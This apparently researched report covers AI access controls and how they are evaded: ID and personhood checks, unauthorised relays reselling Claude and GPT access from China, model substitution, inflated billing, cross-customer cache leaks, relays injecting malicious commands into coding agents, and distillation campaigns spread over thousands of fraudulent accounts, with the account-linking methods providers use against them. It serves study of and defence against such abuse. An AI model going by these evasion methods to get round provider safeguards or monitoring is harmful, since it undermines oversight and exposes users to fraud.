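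Cryptographers can meet both requirements in several ways. In a typical design, the issuer first confirms that an applicant is a real person who doesn't yet hold one of its credentials. The applicant's phone creates a secret key *k*, which the issuer certifies without seeing it. When the person signs up to a service *s*, the phone computes a pseudonym *P* = *F*(*k*, *s*) and sends it with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that an issuer certified the key but doesn't reveal the key or its owner. The key always produces the same pseudonym at a given service, so the service can detect a second registration. At another service it produces a different pseudonym, and the two companies cannot tell that both belong to the same person.

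This would be a strong defence against splitting. The actor who spread 12 flagged requests over six accounts would need six credentials, and a ban on one pseudonym would still apply if the actor changed email address or payment card. A person could collect one credential from each issuer that a service accepts, but someone who wanted a thousand accounts would have to find hundreds of other people willing to lend their credentials.

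Personhood credentials do much less against handover, because presenting one, like logging in, shows only that the user has it. If a man rents out his credential, the service sees the same pseudonym as before and has no reason to suspect a change. Adler and colleagues recognise that people may steal or transfer credentials, and discuss expiry dates and renewed checks as partial remedies. Limiting each person to one credential may help a little, since someone who lends theirs out risks being banned from the service, but that is a small loss to a person who never meant to use it.

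The basic credential also doesn't prove age. An issuer could certify that a holder is over 18 in a similarly private way, but an adult could then lend that proof to a child.

### Privacy, exclusion and wrongful lockout

Privacy is the most common objection to identity checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* points out that the data include templates of facial geometry, and that a face, unlike a password, cannot be changed after a leak. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* describes distrust of Persona after researchers found that it had checked people's biometric data against government watchlists. Discord, a chat service, then dropped its plan to work with Persona. Some Claude users also suspected that Anthropic would use the ID checks to enforce a US government order that barred foreigners from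 its newest models. An Anthropic engineer replied that the change was unrelated to the order and affected only a small subset of users. Gizmodo adds that most US driving licences don't show citizenship anyway.

The companies say they limit the data they collect and keep. OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, never the ID or selfie, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. Anthropic leaves the images on Persona's systems, where Anthropic staff can view them, for example to decide an appeal. It rules out using them for training or marketing. These limits reduce the damage a breach could do but can't remove the risk. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained the ID photographs of about 70,000 users through an outside customer-service supplier. Many of those users had submitted the photographs to appeal decisions about their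 age.

Strong privacy protection also makes a handover harder to detect. If Persona deletes a customer's selfie within a week, nobody can compare it with the face of the person using the account a year later. The provider would have to ask for the ID again or keep a facial template for as long as the account exists. Behavioural estimates avoid storing faces, but they involve continuously analysing what people talk about and when. Privacy therefore gives a provider some reason to check only once, which is what OpenAI does.

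Identity checks also exclude some honest users who can't provide the required proof. Anthropic rejects digital IDs, temporary paper IDs and student cards, partly because a copied or borrowed image is easier to misuse than a physical document. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. OpenAI's selfie option helps some of them where it is available. Adler and colleagues want several issuers for personhood credentials so that no single institution can shut a person out, but each additional issuer also gives everyone a chance to get another credential.

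The harm from a wrongful decision depends on what the provider does next. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager keeps the account and most of its functions, and can ignore the request for a selfie. A Claude user whom Anthropic mistakes for a minor can lose all access until an appeal succeeds. Couriers can lose wages. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost access to his Uber Eats account in 2021 after the company said his selfies did not match his profile. He brought a discrimination claim with support from Britain's equality regulator, and Uber settled it in 2024. The company maintained that the automated check had not caused his loss of access and that its staff reviewed such decisions. If a provider repeats a check every week, even a small error rate will eventually affect many honest people, so the provider needs a quick appeal process that does not depend on the same camera.

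## Services that resell model access through pooled accounts

A relay service forwards its customers' requests to a model through accounts or keys that the relay controls. Some relays are ordinary businesses that tell customers where their requests go. Others sell access without the model provider's permission, often to people in countries the provider excludes. An unauthorised relay combines pooling (many customers share each account), splitting (one operator runs many accounts) and handover (the people making the requests did not open the accounts).

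### One request from customer to model and back

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai wants Claude to fix an error in her code. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. So she signs up with a relay, pays in yuan, and sets her coding program to contact the relay instead of Anthropic. The relay checks her balance, picks one of its own Claude accounts, and forwards her request with that account's credential attached. Anthropic's server treats the request as coming from that account, runs the model, and sends back the answer. The relay charges her balance and passes the answer on to her.

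The user's connection to the relay and the relay's connection to the model provider are both encrypted, but the relay decrypts everything that passes through it. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the relay can read and change the request and the answer, use a different model, and report any usage figure.

| | Customer | Relay | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
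| Who is asking | Herself | Her relay account, network address and payment | The relay's account and network address |
| Text of the request | What she wrote | What she wrote and what it forwarded | What the relay forwarded |
| Model that answered | The name the relay gives her | The model it called | Its own model, if the request got that far |
| Usage | The relay's count | The provider's count and its own | Its own count, charged to the relay's account |

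If she bought access from a reseller who in turn buys from the relay, even the relay may know only the reseller.

### Suppliers, operators and customers

In China these services are called transfer stations (中转站). Qian (2026) describes the trade in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, drawing on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, so her account is a better source on how the market works than on its size.

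Account suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk, getting past sign-up and identity checks by using false details or paying real people to complete them. Relay operators run the forwarding software, take payment through WeChat or Alipay, and replace accounts as providers close them. Their customers include students, professors, hobbyists, software companies and people who build the access into their own products. Secondary resellers buy wholesale and sell to individuals on Taobao, an online marketplace. Almost nobody runs the whole chain. If Anthropic shuts down one operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian estimates that a replacement can be running within hours.

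Starting a relay costs little. In *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an operator named Mo Li told China Newsweek that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan was enough, and that his own software had at times served dozens of people a day from a single account. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found that most resellers use two open-source programs. Both programs also have legitimate uses, such as helping companies spread requests over several keys. Resellers do little to hide their business. In *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, one occupant of a Beijing office building told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

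### Prices and three sources of profit

Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Qian found that relays usually charge one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar, and puts the discount at 70% to 90%. Sellers quote their prices as a "multiplier" of the official price, so at 0.1 the customer pays 10 cents for a dollar's worth of use. China Newsweek quotes an advertisement offering a multiplier of 0.07, and Mo Li had seen competitors go as low as 0.03.

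Chinese developers explain these prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals" (一鱼三吃). The first source of profit is the markup on cheaply acquired access. Operators collect free trial credit, buy other people's unused quota, exploit corporate and educational discounts, or split one flat-price subscription among several customers. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards and cost the operator almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how many. Mo Li, who defends splitting accounts as legal, believes that relays whose costs are below a tenth of the official price mostly depend on illicit sources.

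The second source of profit is cheating the customer, either by substituting a cheaper model or by overstating the tokens used. For example, if an operator advertises a multiplier of 0.1, or 10% of the official price, but triples the token count, the customer pays 0.1 × 3 = 30% of the official price. The third source is selling customers' conversations, for which the evidence is much weaker.

### Evidence of substituted models and inflated bills

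In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", their term for services that sell access through their own credentials, bypass regional limits and do not disclose where they send requests. They searched the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences and found that 21 of 92 projects using language-model APIs had called at least one shadow API. By tracing the addresses of these APIs through other code repositories, they identified 17 services used in 187 academic papers. They could not verify who operated 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the study was written.

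Zhang and colleagues then audited eight models at each of three popular services, using a fingerprinting program that compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the right model only loosely. In tests on servers the researchers set up themselves, the program was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged a server running the advertised model 3% of the time, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain 11 mismatches.

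Some of the 11 cases look like fraud. The model one service sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the models two services sold as GPT-5 resembled another small open model. But in four cases the fingerprint pointed to a newer or larger model than the customer had requested, which an operator is unlikely to have substituted to save money.

In the best-known result, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on questions from the US medical licensing exam through Google's own API and about 37% through the three shadow APIs. The fingerprint matched Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, though loosely at one, which weakens Qian's reading of the drop as a sign of model swapping. Changed settings or a forwarding fault could also produce such a drop. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but the drop is equally harmful to a doctor or researcher relying on the answers,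 whatever caused it.

Wu and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 20 relays in 2026. They chose questions that the real model usually answers correctly and cheaper ones often miss, then compared each relay's accuracy with that of the official API. They flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). One low-price relay answered 70% of the Opus questions correctly, against 99% for the official API, and the gap was similar when they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Other results were less stable, and seven of 35 relay–model pairs gained or lost a flag between rounds.

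A relay that substitutes another model only some of the time is hard to detect. In simulations where a quarter of the supposed Astra answers came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, the test detected the substitution in only 4% of runs. After a first batch, Wu and colleagues considered only relays with an English interface that accepted cards or PayPal, which excludes much of the Chinese market that Qian describes.

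For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of them and confirmed that the relay had charged for the extra tokens. The relay may have added long hidden instructions to each request or invented the number, and a customer cannot tell which.

A dishonest relay can also attack the customer's computer, because coding agents act on the answers they receive. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 relays by Liu and colleagues. Nine of the relays inserted malicious commands for an agent to run, and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. Wu and colleagues confirmed no such insertion in 3,332 responses, but their simple requests involved no agent to hijack and no credentials to steal, so the two results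 are compatible.

### The claim that relays sell customers' logs

A relay can store everything that passes through it, and records of skilled programmers working with Claude would be valuable to a company training its own model. Qian reports that several Chinese developers say the cheap access is a way to attract customers and the real profit comes from the logs. She says it is unverified whether operators systematically collect and sell the logs, or who buys them.

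Other sources claim more firmly that relays sell user data, but they add little proof. China's Ministry of State Security (2026), in *“AI中转站”，风险要防范*, warned in June that some relays secretly keep user data and sell it to model developers for training, but it named no relay or buyer. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that people package and sell complete conversation records, especially from programming. She may have learnt this from her work, but the article gives no case. Datasets of Claude's answers circulate publicly with no clear origin. They could have come from relay logs or from someone who paid for the answers and published them.

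Wu and colleagues point out that outside testing can't show whether a relay stores conversations, because a relay that stores them can still return correct answers. Low prices don't prove that a relay sells logs either, since free credit, stolen cards and false token counts can also make discounts possible. Evidence would have to come from a buyer, a former operator or a seized server.

### Safeguards that weaken

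Regional limits fail most directly. Anthropic applies them to the relay's account, which appears to belong to an eligible customer in a supported country. It never sees the programmer in Shanghai, and her use counts towards the wrong country in usage statistics. Qian hints that this helps explain why Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026.

If a request sent through a relay suggests that someone is planning an attack, Anthropic can identify the account that sent it, but only the relay can connect it to a customer. An authorised application could send an end-user identifier with each request, but an unauthorised relay that did so would reveal that it was reselling access.

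Suspension then punishes the wrong party. Suppose the invented three-flag rule applies to a relay with 1,000 customers and 50 accounts. In one month, one customer sends 12 flagged requests and the others set off 20 flags by accident. If the relay assigns each request to an account at random, about 1.3 accounts reach three flags on average. The relay loses one or two accounts and buys replacements, and the customer who sent the 12 requests may not notice. Because there is only about an 8% chance that any of the 50 accounts received three of that customer's requests, a reviewer who opens a suspended account will usually find a few unrelated flags from different people.

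Account history also becomes less useful, because a relay spreads one person's requests over many accounts and mixes them with strangers' requests. Qian shares OpenAI's concern about harmful projects divided into innocent-looking steps across accounts. Anthropic once used Clio, a system that looks for patterns across conversations, to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam from similar prompts. Comparing texts can expose repetitive spam even when the accounts look unrelated, but the steps of a carefully divided project may have little in common.

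### Safeguards that still work

Refusal training and request filters don't depend on which account sends a request, so they should work the same on requests relayed through a reseller. A program that calls a model through an API normally sends the earlier conversation with each new message, so these safeguards keep the context even if the reseller switches accounts partway through. But they can't connect the conversation to one the same person had last week.

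This protection works only if the relay forwards the text unchanged to the advertised model. If the relay substitutes an open model on another company's server, the original provider's filters never run. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests to the shadow APIs and scored how harmful the answers were. With one known jailbreak method, GPT-5-mini's answers scored 0.04 through one shadow API and 0.02 through OpenAI. With another, Gemini-2.5-flash's answers scored about 0.67 through the shadow APIs and 0.90 through Google. A relay can thus make a model look more or less safe than it is, which is a problem for anyone who studies model safety through one.

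### How pooling mixes customers in the provider's cache

Providers also use accounts to keep customers' data apart, and pooling can undo this even when the relay is honest. When many requests begin with the same long text, such as a coding agent's standard instructions, the provider can process that text once and reuse the result, which is called prompt caching. Each reply includes the number of tokens that came from the cache. Providers keep a separate cache for each organisation or workspace, but a relay may put hundreds of customers in the same one.

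Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested the consequence with two relay accounts, here called Alice's and Bob's. Alice sends a long random text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated text. If *h* is the number of tokens read from the cache, the telling pattern is

[0, *h*, *h*, 0].

Bob's first request reuses cached work that only Alice's request could have created, so he learns that another customer has already sent that text. The last request checks that the cache does not report a match for everything.

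Sun and colleagues ran five open-source relay programs, none of which gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. With a shared credential, all five leaked between accounts for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers also tested 28 model listings on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, and found leaks between accounts on 12 of them, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic. They used their own accounts on both sides of every test, so they read no real customer's data.

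The immediate risk to most customers is modest. An attacker can test only for text they already have, and they learn only that someone on the same shared credential used it. They could still confirm that a leaked company prompt is genuine. On one route, Sun and colleagues reconstructed eight consecutive pieces of a text they had planted, but this required precise cache reports, stable routing and a short list of candidates for each piece.

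A relay can't always fix this by buying more accounts. Anthropic allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces, so a relay with 101 customers in one organisation has to put at least two of them in the same workspace. Sun and colleagues propose that the relay insert a label derived from each customer's identity between the shared public instructions and the private text. Customers would then reuse the public part but not one another's private part. The researchers estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

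An unauthorised relay must weigh the savings from caching against the risk of bans. Qian notes that frequent switching between accounts breaks the cache, so customers pay full price for text that would otherwise be nearly free. Keeping each customer on one account saves money but gives the provider a more coherent history to monitor.

### Free allowances turned into APIs

Free chatbots are another source of access. Hou, Wang and colleagues (*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, 2026) studied software that turns free website or app access into an API for other programs. They found 513 such projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, containing 1,588 separate routes to 64 AI services. About half of the projects used DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT.

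Pooled accounts put usage limits at risk. On 304 routes (19.1%), the software could choose or rotate among several accounts, so a user who ran out of one account's allowance could continue on another's. Using the other routes can still break the rules by passing on access meant for one person or one purpose. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could examine, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved, and 48 restricted account sharing.

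These figures are counts of code projects and don't measure traffic. Someone may use only one account with a program that supports rotation, and many of the projects may have few users, since the ten most popular received 89% of the stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Hou and colleagues also found that 93% of the projects dated from 2026, which suggests rapid growth, although the study would miss older projects that their owners had deleted. The study excludes paid subscriptions and developer APIs, so it covers only part of what relays sell.

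### What companies and governments have done

On 5 September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations from using its services, wherever they operate, if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. Until then, a Chinese company could buy access openly through a subsidiary in a supported country such as Singapore. The rule is effective against companies whose ownership Anthropic can look up, but it does not help identify a relay's customers. A subsidiary that loses its own account may start buying access through a relay.

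According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Aaron Cody, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Even reliable records of account holders' nationalities would not have shown the nationalities of people using the models through a reseller's pooled accounts.

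Anthropic has also tried to detect resale from within its own software. *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code*, published by Expert Insights, reports that a researcher found a hidden tracker in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, that sent data about users. Anthropic called it an experiment against unauthorised resellers and against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, and then removed it. Hiding a signal in the text of a request is technically attractive because the signal could pass through a relay that forwards the text unchanged. But secret tracking also affects honest customers, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned Claude Code from 10 July over security concerns.

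In their Lawfare article *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) call the resale illegal and argue that the US government already has the tools to act against the resellers. The resellers they describe work in Beijing and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. US authorities have little direct power over people in Beijing and would probably have more success acting against the foreign suppliers of accounts, payment and servers.

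The Chinese authorities object to relays for their own reasons. The Ministry of State Security's June notice concerns the safety of Chinese users' data, unlicensed transfers of data abroad, fake models and hidden malicious code. The ministry lists getting around foreign providers' restrictions as one of the conveniences that attract users, and it advises people to choose authorised platforms. A signed commentary in the official Legal Daily that October, *向AI账号共享灰色交易说“不”*, goes further, urging regulators to punish bulk account sales, unauthorised relays and the resale of API keys. It is one writer's opinion, not a legal ruling, and it also defends AI companies' right to set their own prices.

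Chinese police have acted in at least one case. In May 2026 a Shanghai operator known online as Guapi announced that he had spent 37 days in detention for illegally obtaining access to models. He expected a conviction and said he could not refund his customers. Shao told China Newsweek that bypassing a foreign platform's technical protections may count as illegally entering a computer system under Chinese law. Other operators closed their sites or looked for official authorisation.

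TMTPost's *AI中转站的生死一梦* (2026) gives a rough industry guess that 60% to 70% of the relays findable online disappeared in the three months after May, though there is no official count. The article adds that small relays often last only one to three months and return under new addresses. Many of the relays that disappeared may therefore have closed without police pressure, or reopened since.

It is unclear whether the ChatGPT account closures that users reported on 7 November 2026 had anything to do with resale. EconoTimes collected reports of closures affecting shared team accounts and free API accounts, which would fit a campaign against pooling. Pro subscriptions were also closed, according to the reports, including one that its owner had used for five years. Most of these users said they had received no email, only a message at login that the account had been deleted or deactivated. EconoTimes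 gives no cause and no statement from OpenAI.

### Whether blocking access creates the market

Qian argues that blocking rarely stops determined users but makes access more expensive, which creates a profitable business for anyone who can sell it for less. China's internet censorship created a similar business in VPNs, services that disguise where a user is connecting from. In her view, each new check at Anthropic has produced a new trade in getting past it, which people with more dangerous aims than writing software can also use.

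There is good evidence that the restrictions create some of the demand. Most researchers who used shadow APIs in their papers worked in places such as China, where the official services are unavailable. The South China Morning Post's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that Chinese developers want US models because they are better at coding, despite rapid progress by Chinese companies.

Low prices also create demand for relays. Hou and colleagues found many projects that repackage DeepSeek and Qwen, which are Chinese services. The ten discount relays that Wu and colleagues tested were available in the United States, where customers can buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic opened Claude to China at its official price, a relay charging a tenth of that would keep many of its customers. Those who left would probably be the ones most worried about their code, such as established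 companies, and Anthropic would then have an account for each of them. But it would also give up a restriction that still has some effect, since relay users risk getting the wrong model, receiving a false bill or losing their money when the service disappears.

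## Distillation campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

AI companies also use relays to distil a rival's model, which means training their own models on its answers. The stronger "teacher" model can also grade the weaker "student" model's answers or clean up its training data. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for doing this with its models. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model without permission. A single account doing this would soon stand out, so the campaigns that US companies describe split the work across a very large number of accounts.

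### The three campaigns of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three wanted Claude's skill at coding and at multi-step work with software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that Chinese censors would accept, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

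The companies reached Claude through relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity against their own models that month, according to Just Security.

### Why a limit on each account can miss a campaign

The 16 million exchanges averaged roughly 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. A programmer whose coding agent sends a new request after every step could reach that number within days. If a provider had limited each account to 1,000 exchanges a month, the companies could have run the whole campaign in one month without exceeding the limit by spreading their requests evenly. The provider could lower the limit to 500, but the companies could then use 32,000 accounts, while an honest customer with one account would have to stop working once they reached it.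 Limits do make a campaign more expensive, because the operator has to buy more accounts.

Usage also varied widely around the average. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which implies an average of more than 3,400 exchanges per account, compared with about 560 for the remaining accounts. Some accounts may have sent tens of thousands of requests and others almost none, so a limit might have caught the busiest.

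Later accusations include dates, which allow estimates of daily use. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, reported in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running an even larger campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives figures for several companies.

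| Activity | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu, cleaning copied reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

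The September report attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The June letter covers part of the same period, so the two totals cannot be added together.

Moonshot's accounts would have been the hardest to notice. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Real people had written these requests for their own purposes, so an account that sent six a day would have looked much like an ordinary customer's. Alibaba's 850 a day is more conspicuous, but a legitimate business whose product uses Claude may send far more.

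### How account linking works

To see a campaign as a whole, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together. It first records details about each account, such as how the customer pays, which network addresses the requests come from, when they arrive and how the prompts are worded. Software then links any two accounts that have enough in common. Accounts connected by these links form a group, and the provider adds up the group's activity as if it came from one actor. In the earlier three-flag example, linking just two of the six accounts could expose them both.

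In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was distributing one stream of work over many accounts. Prompts can also link accounts. Anthropic gives the example of one that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

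Some signals are much stronger evidence than others. A simple way to combine them is to multiply the odds that two accounts have the same operator by a factor for each signal they share:

odds after the comparison = odds before × factor for signal 1 × factor for signal 2.

The factor is how many times more common the match is among accounts with the same operator than among unrelated ones. In an invented example, the odds that two randomly chosen accounts have the same operator are 1 to 1,000,000, and a shared network address has a factor of 1,000. The shared address raises the odds to only 1 to 1,000, so the accounts probably still belong to different people. If they also share a payment card, with a factor of 100,000, the odds rise to 100 to 1.

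Linking accounts shows that they belong together, but not who runs them. Anthropic says it used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt, to trace some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

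### Clio and patterns across conversations

A provider can also start from the conversations and look for accounts afterwards. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers and uses these to group summaries with similar meanings into clusters. A model then names and describes each cluster and arranges them into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. To protect privacy, Clio drops clusters that involve too few accounts or conversations.

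This approach suits abuse that is visible only in bulk. Clio exposed a search-engine spam network in which no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. But a cluster may also form because thousands of unrelated programmers hit the same bug, so analysts need payment, timing or network data to distinguish a coordinated campaign from a popular question. Anthropic says it uses classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" of API traffic against distillation, and these look for similar patterns. An attacker can also divide a harmful task among accounts so that no single account reveals its purpose.

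### Linking strangers by mistake

Even a very accurate system for linking accounts makes mistakes, because it has so many pairs to compare. One million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If the system wrongly links one unrelated pair in a billion, it creates about 500 false links, and each can join two unrelated groups of accounts.

The provider can require more evidence before it links accounts, but then it will miss more of the careful operators. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. These methods weakened several of the signals usually used to link accounts.

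Multiplying the factors is also misleading when several signals have the same innocent cause. Suppose 200 students use a university network to complete the same assignment the evening before it is due. Their network address, prompts and timing all match because they are taking the same course. A system that treats these as three independent clues will greatly overestimate the probability that one person controls all 200 accounts. Separate payment cards would be evidence of separate users, but students with free accounts have no cards to compare.

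Relays cause a different problem because one operator runs the accounts but strangers use them. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic can justify banning the whole group, since an unauthorised relay breaks its terms whoever the customers are. But if it counted every request as Alibaba's, it would exaggerate Alibaba's campaign and accuse the relay's other customers of taking part. To separate the customers, it has to rely on what the relay forwards, mainly the prompts. Anthropic gives no error rate for this step, so outsiders cannot tell how precise its totals are.

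The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that model providers cannot reliably distinguish a relay's mixed traffic from normal use, and that blocking the relay's network addresses would also affect legitimate businesses.

The harm from a false link depends on what the company does next. Anthropic says it may ask suspicious users to verify their identity, and bans those who fail. A wrongly linked student with a passport could keep her account, although a relay may also pay someone to pass the check. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recommends a riskier measure. It advises companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. An honest customer who received such answers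 might never find out, and would have no ban to appeal.

### Sharing indicators between companies

A distiller can also split a campaign across companies. CNAS gives the example of someone who queries the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each of which sees only part of the activity. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their prompts or the answers with the models' developers. This protects confidential business data, but it may also prevent a developer from investigating the use of its own model.

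Companies can partly overcome this by sharing indicators of a campaign, such as network addresses, account details and patterns of behaviour. In February Anthropic said it was sharing these with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, and that partners who had seen the same actors had confirmed some of its attributions. The NSA, CISA and FBI want companies to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and services that route requests to several models.

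According to CNAS, legal uncertainty slows information sharing between companies. Companies worry that competition law may restrict cooperation between rivals, and that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, may prevent them from disclosing customer records. CNAS wants the government to clarify that companies may share signals that do not reveal what customers wrote. It proposes a shared database of hashes (short codes computed from suspicious prompts), modelled on one that technology companies use against terrorist content. Matching hashes at two companies would suggest a common campaign without either company revealing the prompt.

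An ordinary hash changes completely if someone changes one word, so the companies would have to hash the shared template or use a method that gives similar prompts similar codes. CNAS suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that some AI developers already use to share information, could run the scheme. But in June the forum did not include xAI, and the scheme would miss activity at any company outside the forum. A shared database could also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly linked a customer to a campaign, that customer might lose access to several services.

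### Accusations and replies

The White House took up the companies' complaints in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. Asia Times quotes the memorandum's claim that foreign groups, mostly based in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection. The White House promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had approved a bill that would require a public list of the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

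Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, had no answer from the company either. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic also accused in September. Tian called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. The second point is true, but it does not address whether Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

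After US officials accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, China's commerce ministry said the claims had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

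Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because the account records are private, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The US agencies' advisory supports Anthropic's general claim, but at least one detail is puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 dates from January 2025. The agencies may have had later updates of DeepSeek's models in mind, but that would not explain why the advisory dates the distillation to before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out.

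The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also disputed. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers saw no evidence for this, and some of them credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations. The agencies repeated the accusation in September. Anthropic's detailed account of Moonshot that month mainly concerns Claude Opus and does not mention Fable.

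### How much distillation matters

The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. CNAS also considers it a serious threat, but concedes that nobody can measure its effect precisely. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Analysts have neither the Chinese companies' data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars the experiment would cost. Chinese models come closest to US ones in science and programming, the skills that may be easiest to distil, but Chinese companies may also have invested most in these skills because they are commercially valuable.

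CNAS bases its argument partly on volume, citing an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges of February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. A third of the February total would be about 8 to 21 times that amount, not greater "by orders of magnitude", as CNAS says. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges, or about 1%. If these were of average length, they contained about 1 billion to 4 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 examples.

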